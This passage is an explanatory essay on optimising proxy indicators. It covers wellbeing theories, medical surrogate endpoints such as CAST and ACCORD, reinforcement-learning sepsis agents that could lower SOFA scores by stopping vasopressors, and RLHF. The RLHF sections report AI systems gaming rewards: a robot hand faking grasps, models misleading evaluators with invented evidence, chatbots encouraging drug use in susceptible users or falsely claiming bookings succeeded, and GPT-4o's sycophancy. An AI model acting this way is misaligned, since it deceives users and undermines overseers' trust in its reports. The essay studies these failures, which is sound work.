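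Sen's conclusion is convincing here because people can check health in other ways. Applying it to satisfaction with life as a whole is riskier. Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, and some of them strongly object when others attribute these reports to low expectations. They may have found other things worth doing, or know more about living with a disability than their critics do. Hedonists and life-satisfaction theorists can take such reports more or less at face value. Objective-list theorists have to explain why their list is a better guide to a person's well-being than the person's own judgment.

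### What would a maximiser do?

Disagreements between theories of wellbeing have little practical effect while people improve wellbeing by ordinary means. A cure for a painful disease makes patients feel better, raises their satisfaction, gives them what they want and lets them do more with their lives. But a powerful system that looks for the most efficient way to raise one indicator may find a method that improves wellbeing according to only some of the theories.

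In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a programmer who has to turn the aim of promoting happiness into a precise goal for an AI. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI could paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. An article published by the IEET, a technology ethics institute, describes how Bostrom continues the example. If the programmer forbids direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal becomes making people happy, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and keep everyone in constant bliss. According to Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*, Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", meaning that the AI achieves its stated goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions.

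A system that maximised reported satisfaction would have cheaper options. It could ask its question just after good news or through a charming interviewer. It could also convince people that nothing better was ever possible for them, which would do to everyone what the college's closure did to the worker. Here is how the four theories would judge these outcomes:

| | Hedonism | Life satisfaction | Desire | Objective list |
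|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paralysed smile, same feelings** | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| **Electrodes giving constant pleasure** | Success | Unclear | Failure for most people | Failure |
| **Experience machine** | Success | Success, unless satisfaction must be informed | Failure for most people | Failure |
| **Lowered hopes, higher score** | Success only if people feel better | Success, unless satisfaction must be autonomous | Usually no gain | Usually no gain |

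The paralysed smile is the easy case, because every theory treats smiles only as a sign of something else. Electrodes are a harder case, because someone overwhelmed by bliss may no longer be judging their life at all, so it's unclear whether they are satisfied with it. They may also come to want the electrodes more than anything else. A desire theorist who counts only present desires would have to call the result a success, while one who counts what people wanted beforehand would not. Some hedonists would object too. John Stuart Mill thought some kinds of pleasure were better than others, and the electrodes might supply only the lower kind.

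Defining well-being as an objective list of goods, such as friendship, achievement and knowledge, rules out the outcomes most like Bostrom's examples, but a system would still need to detect each item. If it measured friendship by the number of messages people exchange, it could make them exchange messages all day. It might also give people achievements and knowledge they don't want, and treat their complaints as mistaken.

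## What happened when medicine treated biomarkers as the goal?

Medicine is a good place to see what happens when people act on an indicator, because medical researchers, unlike researchers who study happiness, can count deaths. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. In several large trials, doctors improved a biomarker and researchers then counted how many patients died.

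### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why doctors worried about these beats. An extra beat can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Survivors with frequent extra beats were also more likely to die, even after accounting for how strongly their hearts pumped. Doctors had a set of drugs that got rid of the extra beats.

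Two of those drugs, encainide and flecainide, were already on sale in the United States for patients with dangerous or troublesome arrhythmias. Many doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats caused no symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial from the Cleveland Clinic, cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989.

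The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute wanted to know whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. A pilot study of about 500 patients showed that a larger trial was feasible, but it was too small to measure any effect on survival. The full trial, known as CAST, began in 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a registry entry, gives a target of 4,400 patients. All the patients had a history of heart attack, at least six extra beats an hour, and mild symptoms or none.

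In the trial's unusual first stage, every patient took the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that worked. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the sponsor's summary, the drug had to remove at least 80% of the extra beats and 90% of the short runs of them. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage and 1,727 had passed it. Researchers then assigned these patients at random to an active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. This was a very fair test of the theory, because everyone assigned to a drug had already responded well by the indicator.

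After an average of ten months, the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 730 | 725 |
| **Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests** | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| **Deaths from any cause** | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs had multiplied the death rate by about 2.5. This surprised the safety monitoring board, and the trial's organisers stopped both drugs that April. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, respectively. The researchers could not explain how the drugs increased deaths.

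The researchers continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that they stopped early again because too many patients died in the first two weeks of treatment. In the long-term phase, there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

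How easily the drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats still helped predict the patient's outcome, even though continuing to take the drugs was dangerous. Across both stages of the trial, people whose beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than people whose beats were hard to suppress, and most of that gap remained after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

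The result applies specifically to people who had survived a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the warning to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. That would be a similar mistake, since it assumes a relationship found in one group holds in another.

### Blood sugar and cholesterol

Type 2 diabetes raises blood sugar, which doctors track with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. In observational studies, each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18% higher risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events and a 12% to 14% higher risk of death. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to normal would reduce those risks. It randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to intensive treatment, aiming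 for HbA1c below 6%, or to standard treatment, aiming for 7% to 7.9%.

*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reported that intensive treatment lowered median HbA1c to 6.4%, compared with 7.5% under standard treatment. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The trial's leaders ended intensive treatment 17 months early. Gerstein and colleagues estimated the harm at one extra death for every 95 patients treated for three and a half years. Non-fatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group, so the treatment would have looked successful in a trial that counted only those.

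The cause of the excess deaths is still unclear, and it may not be low blood sugar. Within the intensive group, patients with lower average HbA1c were less likely to die, and the excess deaths seemed to occur among patients who stayed above 7% despite the treatment. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial that also reached a median of 6.4% but had no rise in deaths. ACCORD patients took more drugs, changed doses more often and reached their lower levels quickly, and any of these differences might have caused the excess deaths.

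Higher HDL, the "good" cholesterol, goes with a lower risk of heart disease. In a trial of 15,067 patients who all took a statin, the drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25%. But major cardiovascular events rose from 5.0% to 6.2% and deaths from 0.8% to 1.2%, and the researchers stopped the trial after a median of 550 days, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010).

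Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, but patients with larger rises had died less often, which counted against blood pressure as the explanation for the harm. The researchers also suspected aldosterone, a hormone that the drug increased, but could not determine whether it was responsible. A related drug, anacetrapib, modestly reduced heart attacks and other coronary events in a 2017 trial of about 30,000 people, so the harm probably came from something particular to torcetrapib.

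The LDL result matters more than the HDL one. Statin trials had already shown that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks, so LDL was among the most reliable biomarkers. It was still misleading for a drug that also had another effect.

The newest disappointment, a milder one, involves pelacarsen, a drug that lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle called lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a). Genetic studies had long supported the view that Lp(a) causes heart disease. In a seven-year trial, pelacarsen cut Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). But *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials* (Campbell, 2026) reports that among 8,323 patients with heart disease, the drug did not significantly reduce a combined count of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent procedures. Perhaps lowering Lp(a) late in life cannot undo decades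 of exposure. Genetic studies compare people whose levels differed from birth, and no drug trial can reproduce that.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year CAST stopped its first two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate endpoint. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually break this into four conditions:

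1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment they had tells you nothing more about their outcome.

With $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome, the fourth condition is

$$P(Y\mid S,Z)=P(Y\mid S).$$

A correlation between biomarker and outcome satisfies only the third condition. The fourth matters most, because it requires the whole effect of the treatment to show up in the surrogate. In CAST, extra heartbeats can't have met that condition. Fewer extra beats predicted survival, so if the beats had captured everything the drugs did, patients on the drugs would have died less often than patients on placebo.

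The criteria are hard to use in practice. Checking the second and fourth conditions requires a trial that measures the true outcome, which is the trial the surrogate was meant to replace. And a surrogate that passes the test with one drug may fail with the next, as LDL did with torcetrapib.

There are also objections to the criteria themselves. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criterion even when a treatment changes the outcome without changing the surrogate. Beta blockers may be a real example of a treatment that helps without acting through the biomarker. Maloney wrote that they improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A trial that measured only extra beats could have missed the survival benefit.

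### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a biomarker that tracks health but harms the patient. The simplest of the possible causes is that the drug also raises the risk of death through a mechanism that doesn't involve the biomarker.

Suppose 1,000 heart patients take no drug. Of these, 600 have frequent extra beats and a 10% chance of dying within a year, while 400 have few extra beats and a 4% chance. Assume the beats cause the difference in risk. Another 1,000 similar patients take a drug that leaves only 100 of them with frequent extra beats. If the drug had no other effect, deaths within a year would fall from 76 to 46.

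But suppose the drug also occasionally triggers a fatal rhythm of its own, which adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk:

| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients with frequent extra beats** | 600 | 100 |
| **Deaths among them** | 60 (10%) | 16 (16%) |
| **Patients with few extra beats** | 400 | 900 |
| **Deaths among them** | 16 (4%) | 90 (10%) |
| **Total deaths** | 76 | 106 |

The drug saves 30 people by reducing their extra beats and kills 60 by the other path, so 30 more people die than without it. Patients with few extra beats survive more often in both columns, so a doctor who looked only at patients on the drug would find that the biomarker predicts survival as expected. The fault appears only when the two columns are compared. Among patients with few extra beats, 4% die without the drug and 10% die with it, which violates Prentice's fourth condition.

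In general, if the drug moves a share $d$ of patients into the healthier group, that group's risk is lower by $g$, and the second path adds a risk of $h$, the net change in the death rate is

$$h-dg.$$

Here that is $0.06-0.5\times0.06=0.03$. The biomarker measures $d$, and earlier studies may supply $g$, but neither gives any information about $h$.

The paradox can also occur without a second path. Imagine a drug that improves a biomarker in 90 patients, each of whom gains one day of life as a result. In 10 others, it worsens the biomarker by the same amount, and each of them loses 30 days. The biomarker improves on average, and improving it would help every patient. But the group loses 210 days of life in total, because the drug harms the patients for whom the biomarker matters most. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states more generally that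 neither a strong correlation nor a proven causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome is enough to rule out the paradox.

Stronger assumptions can rule it out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that are sufficient together:

- In both groups, patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- At every level of the surrogate, the treated group has at least as large a share of patients above that level.
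- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do better than untreated ones.

The table above satisfies the first two and fails the third. Researchers can check all three in a finished trial because it has data on the outcome. For a new trial that measures only the surrogate, they have to assume the third. The real problem, according to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026), is how to use past trials to judge the risk that the paradox will occur in the next one.

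### The case for biomarkers

Researchers use surrogates because true outcomes are slow and expensive to measure. If a treatment reduces deaths over the course of a trial from 5% to 4%, the trial needs about 9,000 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the same treatment shifts a biomarker by half a standard deviation, about 85 patients per group are enough, and the results may come in weeks. Patients with a fatal disease may die before the larger trial finishes.

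Some surrogates have proved reliable. In 2016, Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials of blood-pressure treatment and found that each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the death rate by about 13%. Several kinds of drug that work in different ways produced this benefit, so it is unlikely to depend on a side effect of one of them.

Even blood pressure can be a misleading measure of a particular drug's effect on health. ALLHAT, a large American trial, compared several blood-pressure drugs, and its organisers stopped testing one of them, doxazosin, in 2000. Patients on doxazosin had developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older diuretic, although their systolic pressure was only 2 to 3 mm Hg higher.

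HIV causes AIDS, and drugs that suppress viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, keep people from developing it. Doctors also track CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and low counts predict illness. But in two trials with about 5,800 patients, published in 2009, raising CD4 counts with interleukin-2 did not reduce serious illness or death. These results suggest that viral load is the better surrogate because it lies closer to the start of the causal chain. That is only a rule of thumb, since Lp(a) also seemed to be a cause.

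### How regulators use surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants ordinary approval based on some surrogates, such as blood pressure and HIV viral load. Since 1992 it has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Companies were often slow to run these trials, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval. The European Union has a similar route, called conditional marketing authorisation.

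The best evidence on how often these early approvals turn out to help patients comes from cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. They reported in 2024 that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 43% of these uses. Yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and the rest were still undecided.

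The gap between 43% and 63% arises partly because a confirming trial may use another surrogate. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues found among approvals from 2013 to 2023, 19 were based on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer growing. Slower tumour growth is sometimes a benefit in itself, but it doesn't always mean that patients live longer or feel better. A treatment without proof of benefit may still work. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide an effect on survival.

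A drug approved on the basis of a surrogate can stay on the market for years after a trial finds no benefit. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women at risk of an early birth, because it reduced births before 37 weeks, which served as a surrogate for the babies' health. A larger trial in 2019 found no reduction in early births and no improvement in the babies' health, but the FDA did not withdraw the drug until 2023.

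### AI systems trained on severity scores

Researchers who train AI to recommend treatments face the same choice between a slow outcome and a quick indicator. They often study sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because intensive care units keep detailed records of it. Doctors treating sepsis repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and whether to give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI can learn from thousands of these records which decisions led to more reward.

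Survival is the most direct reward, but it is measured only once, at the end of a patient's stay, which makes it hard to tell which of dozens of decisions helped. So many researchers reward the AI for lowering the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025), which draws on records of 17,621 patients, rewards each decision with the negative of the next SOFA score.

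SOFA predicts death well, but *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its circulation score depends partly on the dose of vasopressor. This is a problem when an AI controls the treatment. In the standard scoring table, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point, while a patient on a high dose of noradrenaline gets 4, because a patient who needs that much is very ill. If the AI is rewarded for lowering the score, it can cut 3 points by stopping the drug, before the patient's condition has changed. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which an action improves the indicator without improving the value.

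Later organ failure should count against that decision, but the AI may give it little weight. The 2025 work uses a discount factor of 0.8, so a SOFA score of 20 ten steps later counts as about 2 points today. If a record stops when the patient dies, death also ends the run of negative rewards, much as killing unhappy people would have raised the average in Hibbard's example. Designers can prevent this by adding a separate reward for survival. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares rewards, including one that combines SOFA, blood lactate and survival.

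Other designers add constraints. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a limit on lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, because the SOFA reward does not fully capture some unstable states. That seems sensible, though lactate is also a biomarker. Both this system and the 2026 benchmark also penalise vasopressor use to discourage needlessly aggressive treatment, but the flaw in the SOFA score already discourages using these drugs.

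Evaluations of these systems mostly can't show whether patients would live longer. The 2025 work tests its treatment rules in a simulator built from the records, using the same SOFA reward. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) estimates from past records how three simple rules would perform. Always giving intravenous treatment had the best (lowest) estimated SOFA total, 62.10, followed by 65.92 for treating only patients with a score of 3 or more and 68.63 for never treating. These totals rank the rules by SOFA score rather than survival. The CLOVERS trial (2023) randomly assigned 1,563 sepsis patients to receive less or more fluid and found no clear difference in deaths (about 14% and 15%, respectively).

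*TECM* (2025), which trains a policy for giving the blood thinner heparin to surgical patients with sepsis, also reports mortality and time in hospital. This is an improvement, but figures from past records remain uncertain. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a helpful treatment can look harmful or useless.

At least one system of this type has reached patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to set insulin doses and tested it on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. Blood sugar was a reasonable thing to measure in a first trial, and high blood sugar in hospital is worth treating. But the treatment in ACCORD also lowered blood sugar, and it took a trial of more than 10,000 patients to discover the increase in deaths.

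### Harm without deception or misunderstanding

In CAST, the heart recordings were accurate, the drugs suppressed the extra beats as doctors intended, and the doctors wanted their patients to live. Advertising had played down the danger that the drugs could cause arrhythmias, as Maloney complained, but the deaths didn't depend on anyone being deceived. No one confused extra beats with death, either. In the terms used earlier for AI systems, extra beats were a poor indicator of whether the drugs would help patients survive.

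An AI trained on a poor indicator could likewise do harm even if it were honest about its goal, understood it correctly and pursued it competently. Questioning the AI would not help much if its questioners also believed in the indicator.

The harm was also hard for individual doctors to see. A doctor with 50 patients like those in CAST would have expected one or two deaths in ten months without the drugs and about four with them. Four deaths would have seemed sad but unremarkable among people with damaged hearts, and the survivors' heart recordings would have looked excellent. The trial revealed the harm because it had a comparison group and counted deaths instead of irregular heartbeats.

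Developers of AI systems can run comparisons like this too, but they often lack an outcome as clear as death. To test a chatbot rewarded for users' approval, they would have to check whether its users were better off months later than similar people who used something else. Asking users whether they liked the answers would only measure the indicator again, like counting extra heartbeats instead of deaths.

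## What do models learn when they are trained on human approval?

The standard way to train a chatbot on people's approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It makes chatbots much more useful, but it can also teach them to flatter people and to make wrong answers more convincing.

### The training procedure

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to write from a large amount of text, and usually from some example answers. Training then has three steps:

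1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for thousands of prompts.
2. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score, so that the scores predict which answer a rater would pick.
3. Developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual mathematics. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

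$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. When a rater has picked $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave the rater's actual choice a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave that choice a 27% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible.

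In the third step, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty on KL divergence from the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore pushes the chatbot harder towards high scores.

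In the first step, these formulas replace helpfulness with the rater's choice, and in the second they replace the rater's choice with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model overrates an answer that people would dislike, developers can discover this by showing people the answer. That check may not reveal an unhelpful answer that people like, even if developers show it to more people.

### The robot hand

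An early example of the second problem came from the work that made this method well known. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking non-experts to compare short clips of their behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. Approval was a good indicator for this task because anyone can recognise a backflip.

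Another robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters judged a flat image, so they couldn't tell how far away the hand was. The robot could learn this without any concept of deception. If clips in which the hand happened to line up with the object won more comparisons, training would make that position more common.

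The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. The training method stayed the same, but approval became a better indicator of a real grasp.

### Measuring over-optimisation

In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when training optimises too hard for a reward model's scores. Having people judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models.

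The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The first describes picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, and the second describes reinforcement learning. In both, $R$ is the improvement in the gold score, $\alpha$ reflects how much the answers gain from each unit of drift, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly that gain shrinks as drift increases. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods.

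Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The improvement peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers, and disappears at $d=5$. The researchers had chosen the best-of-$n$ formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the chatbot drifted but didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift.

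These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits those methods too, so they have the same problem.

The 2022 work also had no clear rule for how the results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one using a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable improvement grows roughly like

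$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

More drift therefore helps only while there is enough data to support it, and the amount of drift allowed should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Adding data also helps slowly, since increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

In all of these gold-model experiments, the model that defined the truth also produced the labels. The 2022 paper acknowledges that this leaves out mistakes by the raters and gives the robot hand as an example.

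### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the raters' mistakes on two tasks whose correct answers the researchers already knew. In the first, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had picked the right answer, out of two, to a question about a long passage. In the second, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

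The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on 250 questions from each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of that task and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in approval (percentage points)** | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
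| **Evaluators' error rate** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **Wrong answers that evaluators accepted** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the first column, people ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The trained models were better at supporting wrong answers with invented evidence and consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

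The programming reward approximated human evaluation, even though it required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. The researchers chose it after finding that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning. The models were small by today's standards. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors, though raters in real training often have only minutes too.

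### Chatbots that target susceptible users

Companies can also train chatbots on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This costs less than paying raters, but the chatbot can learn what pleases each kind of user.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on ratings from language models playing the users. The model had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of the new training. In one setting, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because they gave it good ratings when it did. In another, its attempts to book a trip failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

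Unsurprisingly, a chatbot learns to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. More worryingly, in a version of the experiment where only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Because it could tell the groups apart, the good ratings from the other 98% did not discourage this.

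Targeting susceptible users also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when 75% of the data was safety data.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. (A false report of a booking is close to measurement tampering, the subject of the next section.)

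These experiments show what can happen but don't estimate how often it does. No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues describe one of their settings as unrealistic. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can't tailor its answers to a particular rater's weaknesses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large real-world case came a few months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

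OpenAI already used several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed.

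Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results.

Those results were weak evidence because the trial relied on much the same indicator as the new reward. The trial counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model.

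By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials looked good.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Hibbard made a similar change to his proposal in 2004. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with bad advice that they never recognise as bad.

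### Do people prefer flattering answers?

The GPT-4o update was unusually bad, but milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

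The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. According to Fortune (2026), they rated the two kinds of answer as about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

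A newer study suggests that extra flattery has limited appeal. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth left its usual behaviour unchanged. They tested how often each version gave the right answer in the end, after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. They also asked 200 people to each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rate it out of 5.

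| | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy first** | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| **Usual behaviour** | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |

The strongly sycophantic version was right only 8.7% of the time, and people didn't rate it significantly higher than the usual version. Training on ratings like these would favour the usual version over the accurate one, but would do little to reward further sycophancy.

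People may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions affected both. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and found that people's preference for sycophantic answers didn't depend on it. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so their results don't show that anyone preferred an answer they knew to be wrong. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails, and the final emails were about equally good.

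### Does approval usually track help?

Defenders of approval training can reply that these studies are designed to find failures, that raters mostly reward good answers, and that agreeing with someone who is right is helpful. OpenAI made a similar point even after the GPT-4o episode, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

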